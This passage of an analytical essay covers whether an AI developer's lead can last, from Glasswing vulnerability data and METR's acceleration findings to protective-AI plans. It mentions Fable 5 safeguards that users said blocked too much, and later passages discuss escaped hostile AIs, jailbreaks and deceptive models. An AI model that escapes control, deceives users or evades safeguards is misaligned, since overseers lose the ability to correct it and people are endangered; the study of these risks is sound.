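These organisations were probably publishing new discoveries, not just old ones. Software makers usually reserve a public identifier for a flaw once they have confirmed it, and publish the details later. The median wait between reservation and publication fell from 75 days to 22. If the organisations had been clearing a backlog, many of the flaws they published would have had long waits.

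Mythos Preview's share of the increase is harder to establish. Flaws that the organisations credited to their own staff rose from about 4 a month each to 32, which is consistent with the model finding them. But this accounts for only about a third of the total rise, or two fifths including flaws that the makers published without crediting anyone. Reports by outside researchers, who did not have the model, roughly tripled. Many came from people who had not been credited with finding a flaw in 2024. Some of these newcomers may well have been using public AI models, in which case Glasswing organisations would have published many more flaws even without early access.

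The estimate also depends on the comparison group. Against 26 large non-Chinese firms, the increase was only about 40%. Mosk ended that comparison in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June. The comparison with Chinese firms gave fairly small increases in the first two months of access too, of about 27% and 68%, so the shorter period probably explains part of the difference. The Chinese firms are much smaller than the Glasswing organisations and publish under stricter national rules, though Mosk found no sign that those rules or their effects had changed around the launch.

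Mosk then looked at whether repairs had slowed under the extra load. He used flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' discoveries to software makers and records when they ship a fix. Before they had access, Glasswing organisations fixed only 28% of these flaws within 90 days, and a typical fix took about 109 days. With access they were no slower, and his figures rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Teams that package Linux for users also passed on fixes as quickly as before, typically within a day.

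This result covers only flaws that the makers fixed and published. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra published flaws a month across the 13 organisations, whereas the partners reported finding more than 10,000 serious ones in about a month. The totals are not fully comparable because about 50 organisations contributed to the larger one, but the difference suggests that many flaws were still unfixed. A typical repair time of 109 days would also have taken most of the 143 days between the launch and the release of GLM-5.3.

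Organisations outside Glasswing may have benefited indirectly. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers, some of whom had worked only on Glasswing organisations' code. After the launch, that group reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They seem to have moved to software where they faced less competition from the model. But some of the decline may have started before the launch, and the monthly estimates are imprecise.

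### What attackers did

Mosk found no evidence that publishing more flaws helped attackers, who can learn from each one where to look on computers without the fix. The share of Glasswing organisations' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, from a starting level of 1.4%.

This does not mean that attacks became less common. Before and after the launch, these organisations published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. If the total rises from 380 flaws to 630 while attackers still exploit 6.5, the share exploited drops from 1.7% to 1.0%. Attackers were apparently not using the additional flaws. Fixing them may have prevented later attacks, but Mosk cannot tell yet, because attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used in 2026 before Glasswing began. The numbers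 are also too small to rule out a moderate change in attacks, though they do rule out a doubling.

Most of the study covers the defenders' head start, the months when attackers had no open-weight model close to Mythos Preview. It offers little evidence about what happened after GLM-5.3 came out.

In the patch-gap experiment with Firefox, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, which gives some idea of the risk to users who have not yet installed a fix. Mosk's data do not include when users install fixes, so they do not measure this risk. Glasswing gives defenders many more fixes to publish, which makes it more important that users receive each one quickly.

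### Was the danger overstated?

Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws and noted that almost none of the flaws it found had a fix. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. Axios reports that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without such models, which are often more expensive and harder to get. The security company AISLE, which sells a competing product, claimed in June that its system did better than Mythos in several tests.

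The evidence on severity also favours the sceptics. Garrity reports that, among findings both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. In October Anthropic opened a scanning service for open-source projects that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had received 34 reports that are now public. They rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed 6 as low severity and had not yet assessed the other 9. These results come from a single project, and the outside firms confirmed a far higher share of the findings they reviewed.

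VulnCheck adds that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws it can trace to Anthropic. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because attackers exploit few flaws of any kind. Mosk's figure for all software is about 1% within three months. Anthropic also reports flaws privately so that maintainers can fix them before attackers learn of them, and if the programme worked perfectly, attackers would exploit none.

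Some of the flaws were dangerous. One in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, would have let an attacker convincingly impersonate a bank's website. The library's maintainers have fixed the flaw.

The two sides are partly talking about different skills. Schneier's objection is about finding flaws, where the lead looks modest because cheap models also find many of them. The independent tests mostly measure how well a model turns a flaw into an attack, and CAISI and Epoch AI both put Mythos Preview well ahead of other models on that skill at its release. The case for withholding the model was therefore stronger than the case that defenders needed this particular model to search their code. In August Anthropic began to treat the two separately, offering customers scans by Mythos 5 without direct access to the model.

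In any case, some observers think the arrival of followers settles what governments should do. Lawfare argued that governments should prepare for everyone having a model of this level on their own computer, and concentrate on making government and private systems harder to attack.

### Finding flaws or fixing them

Anthropic concluded within seven weeks that progress was now limited by checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than by finding them. The open-source figures support this, since findings rose by about 15,000 between May and November while maintainers fixed about 530 more flaws. Another six months of lead, with everything else unchanged, would mainly have given defenders a longer list of unfixed flaws.

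Flaws were fixed faster when the people who found them could also fix them. In April Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that searches a company's own code and suggests repairs, using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7. Companies fixed more than 2,100 flaws with it in three weeks. By November, after almost seven months of Glasswing, open-source maintainers had fixed 629 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The companies had a weaker model than the one used in Glasswing, but they controlled their own code and could pay people to work on it. The flaws in the two totals may differ greatly in difficulty, but the gap suggests that control and staffing mattered more than the model.

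The evidence on the large partners is mixed. They published many more flaws without slowing their repairs, so they evidently had some spare capacity, but they also seem to have found far more flaws than they could fix quickly. Finding flaws was probably a constraint on them before Glasswing, and the model shifted that constraint to repair.

Anthropic's first commitments were better suited to the earlier constraint, which was finding flaws. The company offered up to $100 million for running its models and $4 million for open-source security groups. The larger sum can also support fixes, since the models can help write them. But people still have to check each fix and get it to users, and a defender with only a few months' lead needs those people in place before the lead begins.

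## Whether a leading AI developer could pull away for good

The argument against a permanent lead assumes that followers match each of the leader's capabilities after a lag, while the leader pays more and more for the next one. The most serious objection is that if a developer's models help build better models, which then help even more, the developer might advance faster than anyone could copy it, without continually hiring more people.

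### How long past leads lasted

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its owner to "achieve complete world domination". A party with that much power could make its lead permanent by stopping everyone else's work. Bostrom thought the chance of one project gaining such a lead would depend largely on how long AI took to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before a second had begun, but if it took decades, several projects could make the transition at the same time.

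To see how far apart rivals usually are, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted badly.

| Technology | First to have it | Approximate lag of the other |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 months |
| Launching a satellite | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Launching a person into space | Soviet Union | 1 month |
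| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | 60 months |

Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. Spying, published information and simply knowing that the technology was possible often helped the second country. Much older leads lasted far longer. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, and Europeans took over a thousand years to master porcelain. But knowledge now spreads much faster, so the six modern cases are a better guide to what a rich and determined rival can do.

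The first row also shows that a large lead becomes permanent only if its owner uses it to hold others back. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann argued for threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. In 1946 the American government instead offered to put nuclear technology under international control. Stalin refused, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

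### How AI research could speed itself up

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains how the feedback works. A model's ability depends on how much computing power its developer uses to train it and on how good the training methods are. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. AI can do some of the researchers' work, so the developer finds better methods sooner and uses them to train a better model, which does more of the work next time.

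When AI speeds up researchers, overall progress speeds up by less. Cotra estimates that for AI to double the overall pace of progress, with computing power growing as before, methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' work and experiments matter equally, and only the researchers speed up, methods improve by the square root of that speed-up, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. They would also use up the easier discoveries sooner, which might raise the requirement to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

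Suppose each doubling of AI ability multiplies the research effort by *a*, because better models do more research, and multiplies the work needed for the next doubling by *b*, because ideas get harder to find. Each doubling then takes *b*/*a* times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if *a* is larger than *b* and slows down if it is smaller.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, and each doubling also doubles the research effort. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the next three take 9 months, just under 7 and about 5. If each needs three times as much work, the next two take 18 and 27 months. AI helps even in the second case, since those doublings would take 36 and 108 months without it, but growth still slows. In the first case, the arithmetic allows endless doublings within four years, which is impossible, so a shortage of chips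 or some other limit would have to interrupt the acceleration.

Nobody knows either number for AI. In computer chips, each doubling of density took about 15% more research than the last. If AI research got harder no faster than that, even weak feedback would be enough for progress to accelerate. But AI research may get harder much faster, and the feedback may be weaker than it looks. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, has examined why writing much more code need not increase research by the same amount. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes coding instantaneous, they can work at most twice as fast until something speeds up the other half.

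### The same lag, a wider gap

When progress accelerates, a leader's advantage in ability can grow even if its lead in time does not. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* compares this to cyclists in the Tour de France. The distance between riders grows on a downhill stretch even if they all pedal equally hard, because those in front reach the slope and speed up first.

The table uses the accelerating example above, in which the first doubling takes 12 months, the second 9, the third just under 7, and so on. The follower takes the same path six months later.

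| Month | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 21 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 28 | 8 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| 33 | 16 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| 37 | 32 | 11.8 | 2.7 |

If ability had doubled every year, the ratio would have stayed at 1.4. In Bostrom's example, a project needs nine months to reach the point where its AI does most of the work of improving itself, and then only three more to reach superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's. A leader with a six-month head start reaches superintelligence three months before the follower reaches the nine-month point.

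The follower still reaches every level six months after the leader, so a defender gets no extra time to prepare for each capability and has more new capabilities to prepare for in those six months. The wider gap helps only if it lets the leader block attacks made with older capabilities or stop the follower from advancing.

Early readers of Bostrom doubted that one project would get so far ahead. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of his chapter, pointed out that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which is presumably advancing about as fast. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the same discussion that he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless its abilities changed very quickly. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano now expects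 very rapid progress soon and has called for a pause.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that the feedback has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

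Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

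Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are counted. From public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace.

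METR measured how fast one company was moving, not how far ahead it was. At the midpoints of AISI's estimates, open-weight models' lag in hacking shrank from about 8 months in 2025 to 5.5 in 2026. If the frontier sped up 1.4-fold over that period, the gap in ability stayed about the same; if it sped up 1.9-fold, the gap grew by nearly a third despite the shorter lag. The comparison is rough because AISI tested only hacking and METR's figures cover much more. It gives no sign yet of a leader pulling out of reach, though unreleased models could be that far ahead.

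### From observation to forecast

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the reason. In the filing it must make before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

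Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its study, thinks, based on the published findings, that Anthropic had already crossed the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise be. They all now think an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that an AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

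These forecasts moved suddenly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's expectations had barely changed, and even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace predicted in the group's earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Mowshowitz, who agrees that progress is speeding up, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

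Even if the forecast is correct, it is uncertain who would benefit. If several companies automate their research within a few months of one another, all of them will progress faster, and each may still have a rival close behind.

### What followers can still copy

Followers learn much from what leaders publish or announce. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI showed how o1's performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer, and this alone made similar models much easier to build. Anthropic evidently thinks that disclosing its own secrets would also help competitors, since it told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

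A follower can also ask the leader's model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. According to SolaScript's *2028* (2026), Anthropic reported in February that Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A leader could prevent this by not selling access to its models, but it would then lose the income that pays for its next advance.

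Selling access to a model also lets followers use it to speed up their own AI research, as the leader does. In May, Anthropic complained in *2028* (2026) that Chinese developers were using American models this way. The leader keeps an advantage if its unreleased models are better than the ones it sells, but only until it releases them or others match them.

Researchers who change jobs take what they know with them, and a rival needs capable people to use that knowledge. China has plenty of such people. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* estimates that about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones.

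Theft would matter even more once AI does the research. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model's parameters. Whoever stole the parameters would immediately gain the leader's AI research staff, but would need enough chips to run it.

Automation could also make secrets easier to keep. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that leaks would drop sharply once AIs did the research, because no human would know the important secrets and no human spy could join the team. The reader also expected a developer far ahead in AI to be much harder to hack. Bostrom made a similar point about staff whom rivals could bribe or poach. He added that a follower who falls too far behind may no longer understand what it is trying to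 copy.

These arguments apply once AI has replaced nearly all the people involved. Until then, people still know the methods, and the company still sells its models. If followers can keep copying until full automation, the leader will enter that stage months at most ahead of its closest rivals.

### Chips are harder to copy

Computing power is a more durable advantage because it depends on chip factories, which can't be downloaded. Anthropic's paper *2028* cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. It also cites an estimate that if the United States tightened its export controls, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

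Anthropic argues that an advantage in chips spreads to everything else, because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better methods, and because AI systems that do research also run on chips. It concludes that if Washington acts, the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

An 11-fold advantage in computing power amounts to a lead of about 18 months, in the middle of Anthropic's range, because the computing power used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year. If both countries' supplies grow equally fast, the lead stays at 18 months. If China's supply halves relative to that of the United States, as Anthropic expects Huawei's to do relative to Nvidia's, the lead grows by about five months. The United States would have to keep increasing the ratio to keep lengthening its lead. These estimates are rough because they assume that both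 sides devote the same fraction of their computing power to training their best models and use equally good methods.

Even so, Chinese models have stayed only months behind, which Anthropic attributes to evasion of the controls as well as talent. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asia, which is legal because the controls cover the sale of chips but not their use from abroad.

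Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it competes with the Chinese developers whose access to chips it wants Washington to restrict, and it asks for laws against copying its models. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* says the paper's timing was no coincidence. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of holding its beliefs like religious doctrine and ignoring evidence against them. The figures on chip production come from outside analysts and are more reliable than the forecast based on them.

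Even taken at face value, Anthropic's favourable scenario describes only a long head start, with China reaching capabilities like those of 2028's American models in 2029 or 2030. A group of countries would share that lead. Export controls also do little to help any one American company pull away from the others, because several of them buy from the same chipmakers.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

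Economists of technology usually expect early leads to fade as rivals invest and imitate. RAND contrasts this view with the claim that a leader in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental work, could make its lead permanent. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI could widen the gap between countries as the Industrial Revolution did, when industrialising countries grew far faster than the rest.

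Forethought offers a detailed case for a lasting lead. Countries have mostly grown at similar exponential rates, which leaves their relative sizes unchanged. After AGI, a country could use its output to make AI and robot workers, which would produce more output, so its growth rate would rise with its size. Suppose one economy is twice as large as another, and so at first grows at 4% a year instead of 2%. Both rates would rise as the economies grew, and the larger economy would be 2.7 times the size of the smaller after ten years and six times its size after twenty.

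Trade makes it harder for a leading country to pull away, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or group of allies would need more than half of world output to prevent this. It thinks such a share is possible, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The leader would also depend on foreign suppliers, especially for chips, and its output would fall temporarily if it stopped trading with them.

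Forethought finds one objection most convincing, which is that others could copy the leader's technologies, for example by buying a robot and taking it apart, instead of having to discover them. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, so many of the new machines would be built outside the United States. The US government would have to block a lot of profitable trade to prevent this. Forethought doubts it would do this, except in an alliance against authoritarian countries or after a small group had seized power.

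A country that outgrew the rest would not necessarily stay ahead, because others could catch up once it reached the limits of technology. Forethought suggests that the leader might claim most of the solar system's resources before then, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. Its lead would then be permanent, because others could not erase a lead in resources by copying its technology.

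Pulling away for good would be even harder for a single company. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's machines, buildings and other physical capital. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would pass that total in nine months. Forethought originally expected doubling to take about a year at first, but now thinks faster growth is more plausible. At one doubling a year, the company would have to keep its monopoly for nearly nine years, against every rival and government with a reason to end it.

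## Plans that rely on a protective AI

In most plans, the owner of a protective AI has to stay ahead of the rest of the world for some time, though it does not have to outgrow it. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed an AI that would guard humanity for up to two centuries. Bostrom has written about a singleton, a single authority over the whole world that nobody can challenge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, thinks the first developers of very powerful AI would need to carry out a pivotal act, a decisive step that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would give the lead to a coalition of democracies. The most familiar idea is a standing defence, in which many AI systems constantly watch for attacks.

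| Plan | How long the lead must last | Who pays | What ends the dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | Up to 200 years | Probably the most powerful governments | The Nanny hands over to a more intelligent AI |
| Singleton | Until nobody can challenge it | Everyone it governs | Nothing, unless it gives up power |
| Pivotal act | Until the act is complete | The developer, and anyone the act harms | Nobody else can build a dangerous AI |
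| Coalition of democracies | Years, possibly permanently | Member countries and their AI companies | Rivals join or stop competing |
| Standing defence | As long as attackers improve | Companies, users and governments | Protection that holds against equally capable attackers |

Staying ahead of rivals takes more and more resources. An AI Nanny, a singleton or a pivotal act could avoid this by stopping rivals from advancing, but a coalition or a standing defence would have to keep committing those resources.

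### The AI Nanny

Goertzel, an AI researcher, imagined an "AI Nanny" about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would be connected to surveillance systems worldwide and control large numbers of robots. Its builders would give it fixed goals, such as ending disease and scarcity and preventing any technology that threatened its work. It would avoid rapidly increasing its own intelligence or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose. Within 200 years, a figure Goertzel chose for convenience, it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI. People would use the time to decide what kind of AI that should be. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, a later paper by Goertzel, also considers a Nanny that would hold back far more intelligent AI permanently.

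Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technological progress, that it lets people do more damage with less money and skill, and that humans are becoming less able to monitor it. He also thinks an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely improve itself without limit. His last premise is the value judgement that a permanent or very long restriction on new technology would be undesirable.

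Much depends on whether a Nanny would be easier to build. One critic told Goertzel it would be harder. Goertzel replied that a Nanny would hardly change itself, so it would avoid the very difficult problem of keeping an AI's goals intact while it rewrites itself. But the Nanny would still have to interpret its goals correctly. Goertzel wanted it to listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals, but he conceded that it might misunderstand that instruction too.

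He also expected the builders to write explicit goals into the system. He thought the job might be harder if the AI's designers only weakly understood how it worked. Today's leading models are closer to that harder case, because developers train them on huge amounts of data and have no explicit list of goals to edit.

The Nanny would also have to notice any rival AI built in secret. Goertzel compares the Nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps, who would have little chance of hiding a project from that person. But the Nanny would have to succeed every time for two centuries. With a 1% chance of failure each year, it would have a 13% chance of lasting 200 years. For a 90% chance, the yearly risk could be no higher than about 0.05%.

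Goertzel accepts that either somebody would have to impose the Nanny on everyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they do now. He dislikes the idea and compares it to government, which he considers offensive but necessary.

### One authority or one decisive step

In 2006 Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. He described this as a possible future and did not recommend a particular design. He later argued that the world might need much stronger global government if technology let small groups cause mass destruction.

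A group with a decisive strategic advantage could create a singleton by force, or governments could create one by agreement. The singleton would have no outside rival to stay ahead of, and could hold back dangerous technologies until its defences were ready. The main danger would come from the singleton itself. People can flee a bad government today, and other countries can resist it, but neither would be possible if one authority governed the whole world. Bostrom has warned that building the tools for total control is risky even if nobody intends to use them that way.

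Yudkowsky argued for a pivotal act in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He expects very powerful AI to kill everyone unless its builders can control it. He argues that restraint by the leading developers would only postpone the disaster, because weaker and weaker groups will be able to build such an AI as computing gets cheaper and methods spread. So he concludes that one of the leading developers must use its AI to stop everyone else while only a few have the technology. His usual example is destroying the world's advanced AI chips. He uses it to show how powerful the AI would have to be, and says it is not what he would actually do.

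A developer needs only a head start to carry out a pivotal act, but would have to trust a new and extremely powerful AI with it on the first attempt. Yudkowsky considers this unavoidable because he thinks an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop everyone else. He does not expect anyone to succeed. His argument is much weaker if a less powerful AI would be enough, such as one that helped governments check whether others were keeping to a treaty.

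A single act might not end the dependence either, because factories could replace the destroyed chips. The developer would have to keep preventing that, much as a singleton would, or find a permanent solution before the factories caught up.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objected in 2022 that developers who plan to act alone frighten everyone else and make cooperation harder. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, goes further, arguing that even a well-behaved AI would spread its builders' values so effectively that many people and countries, possibly including some with nuclear weapons, would object to its existence.

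### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by expanding quickly, securing their supply of chips and keeping chips from their adversaries. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior and offer to share the benefits of AI with a growing group of countries in return for their support. Amodei wrote that the advantage might be only temporary, but hoped the coalition could make it last.

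The members would have to pay for both the race and the benefits they promised others. They would start from a strong position, because companies in the United States and allied countries design most of the advanced chips and make most of the machines needed to manufacture them. Rivals might eventually decide joining was better than competing.

Rival governments might also respond by spending more. Governments that see each other's lead as a threat are close to the runaway case in Richardson's model of arms races. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that an all-out race, driven by the expectation that the winner will dominate for a long time, would seriously endanger American security. The physicist Max Tegmark objected to Amodei's plan in 2024, arguing that nobody yet knew how to control such an AI, so winning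 the race to build it would protect nobody.

A coalition that concentrated on speed might also prepare badly for failures. RAND argues that even modest advantages in resilience and risk management could let countries that don't reach advanced AI first pull ahead later. These advantages would matter most if AI caused serious accidents that spread through infrastructure or supply chains.

### Many defenders against cheap attacks

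The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) calls for a "digital immune system" made up of defensive AI models. The models would learn patterns of normal activity and of known attacks, such as fraudulent card payments or malicious DNA designs. They could then flag anything unusual and contain it before people noticed. Many organisations would share the cost, and no single owner would control the whole defence.

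Antivirus companies have to keep retraining their detectors, and the first victims of a new attack often go unprotected. A protective AI would work in much the same way, so it would probably have the same problems. The harm could be more lasting, though, because banks can refund stolen money but a country may not recover from the first engineered pandemic.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is pessimistic that well-behaved AIs could protect people from one that escapes control. His 2022 essay, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, starts from the premise that somebody will eventually build such an AI, since the methods will spread and some developers will be careless.

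Destruction can be much easier than protection. Someone who releases a new disease needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect billions of people. A human attacker needs food and breathable air, and usually has family or allies who need them too. An out-of-control AI would need neither, so it could use weapons that few people would dare to use.

The defenders would also face limits that the AI they were defending against did not. They generally obey laws, avoid harming bystanders and disagree with one another about what to do. They may also hesitate to let their own AI act quickly and independently because they can't be sure it is trustworthy, and a more capable AI is of limited use if they won't let it do what the defence requires.

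One reply to Byrnes is that an escaped AI would probably start with little money and few computers, and would have to hide from a much larger number of other AIs. It would also depend on the people it threatened until robots could run power stations and chip factories. Governments can also prepare before an attack, for example by improving ventilation in public buildings and passing emergency laws. Byrnes's argument applies mainly to waiting for an attack and then relying on a better AI to stop it.

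### A large share instead of a lead

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, a 2019 essay, Christiano described how people might be safe without any capability lead. In his example, AIs with their own goals control 1% of the world's resources, and people control the other 99% with the help of AIs that do what they want. The people can be treated as 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the hostile AIs. By symmetry, each of the 100 parties can expect to end up with 1% of all influence, so people keep 99%.

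Plans that rely on a protective AI can work only if every strategy a hostile AI could use to gain lasting influence has an equally effective counterpart for people with the same resources. Christiano called this the strategy-stealing assumption, after a game theory proof that the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins in certain games where an extra move can never hurt. If such a strategy existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use it too.

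Christiano treated the assumption as a starting point and listed many ways it could fail. One is that AIs that do what people want may be less capable than AIs that do not, for example because developers must spend time and computing power making them safe. Even a moderate handicap matters if it slows growth. Suppose people start with 99 times the resources of hostile AIs. If people's resources grow by 50% a year while the AIs' resources double every year, the AIs catch up in about 16 years.

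People may also use good AI badly. They may quarrel, fall for manipulation or insist on poor decisions. An AI that defers to its owner even when the owner is wrong will compete less well than one that does not.

The other main difficulty is that the calculation treats influence as a fixed total to be divided. Someone with a small share may be able to destroy, or threaten to destroy, part of everyone else's. If an attack costs $1 million and protection against it costs $1 billion, a hostile AI with $100 million can prepare 100 different attacks, but defenders with 99 times as much money, $9.9 billion, can protect against only nine. Christiano's argument therefore applies best to contests such as trade and investment, while Byrnes is more concerned with attacks that cost much less than the defenses against them.

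### Keeping the protector trustworthy

A protective AI that can search and repair other people's systems could also do great damage to them. Its owner has to prevent outsiders from misusing it and check that it behaves as intended, and has to repeat this work for each new model.

Anthropic's Fable 5, a public model with capabilities similar to those of the restricted Mythos 5, gives some idea of what it takes to prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company, two governments and several outside organisations spent thousands of hours before the model's release trying to defeat its safeguards. Many users complained that the safeguards blocked too much. Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, a policy it admits has hurt it with customers.

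Even so, Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, or ways around its safeguards. Before the release, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that works for a very broad range of requests, but the company thought someone probably would. It therefore aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to detect successful ones quickly. A protective AI that needs this kind of monitoring has a running cost for as long as people use it.

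Checking a model's behaviour can shorten a developer's lead. For example, if a developer finds that its new model deceives users, it may have to hold the model back while fixing the problem. A six-week delay would use up about a third of a four-month lead.

How much of its lead a developer loses to testing depends on whether it can work on the next model during the tests. Suppose it is four months ahead and spends a month testing each model, while its rival does no such tests. If it can keep working, its lead falls to three months and stays there. If work has to stop, it loses a month with every model, and its lead is gone after the fourth. A company that uses its newest model to do AI research cannot fully separate testing from development, because delaying the use of that model also delays the next one.

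Developers or governments could agree in advance on red lines, fixed thresholds at which developers must stop or take much stronger precautions. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found researchers divided over this idea. One called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A precise threshold is easy to enforce but may miss the danger, and one set too early could stop useful work. If a defender is in a race, a mistaken stop also gives followers time to catch up.

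### The power the owner gains

If the tests succeed and the protector reliably does what its owner wants, the owner becomes the main worry. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* points out that human armies depend on morale and trust in their leaders, and that soldiers can mutiny, while an army of AIs that obeyed its owner could not. The essay makes the same point about companies, whose staff may not share their employer's values.

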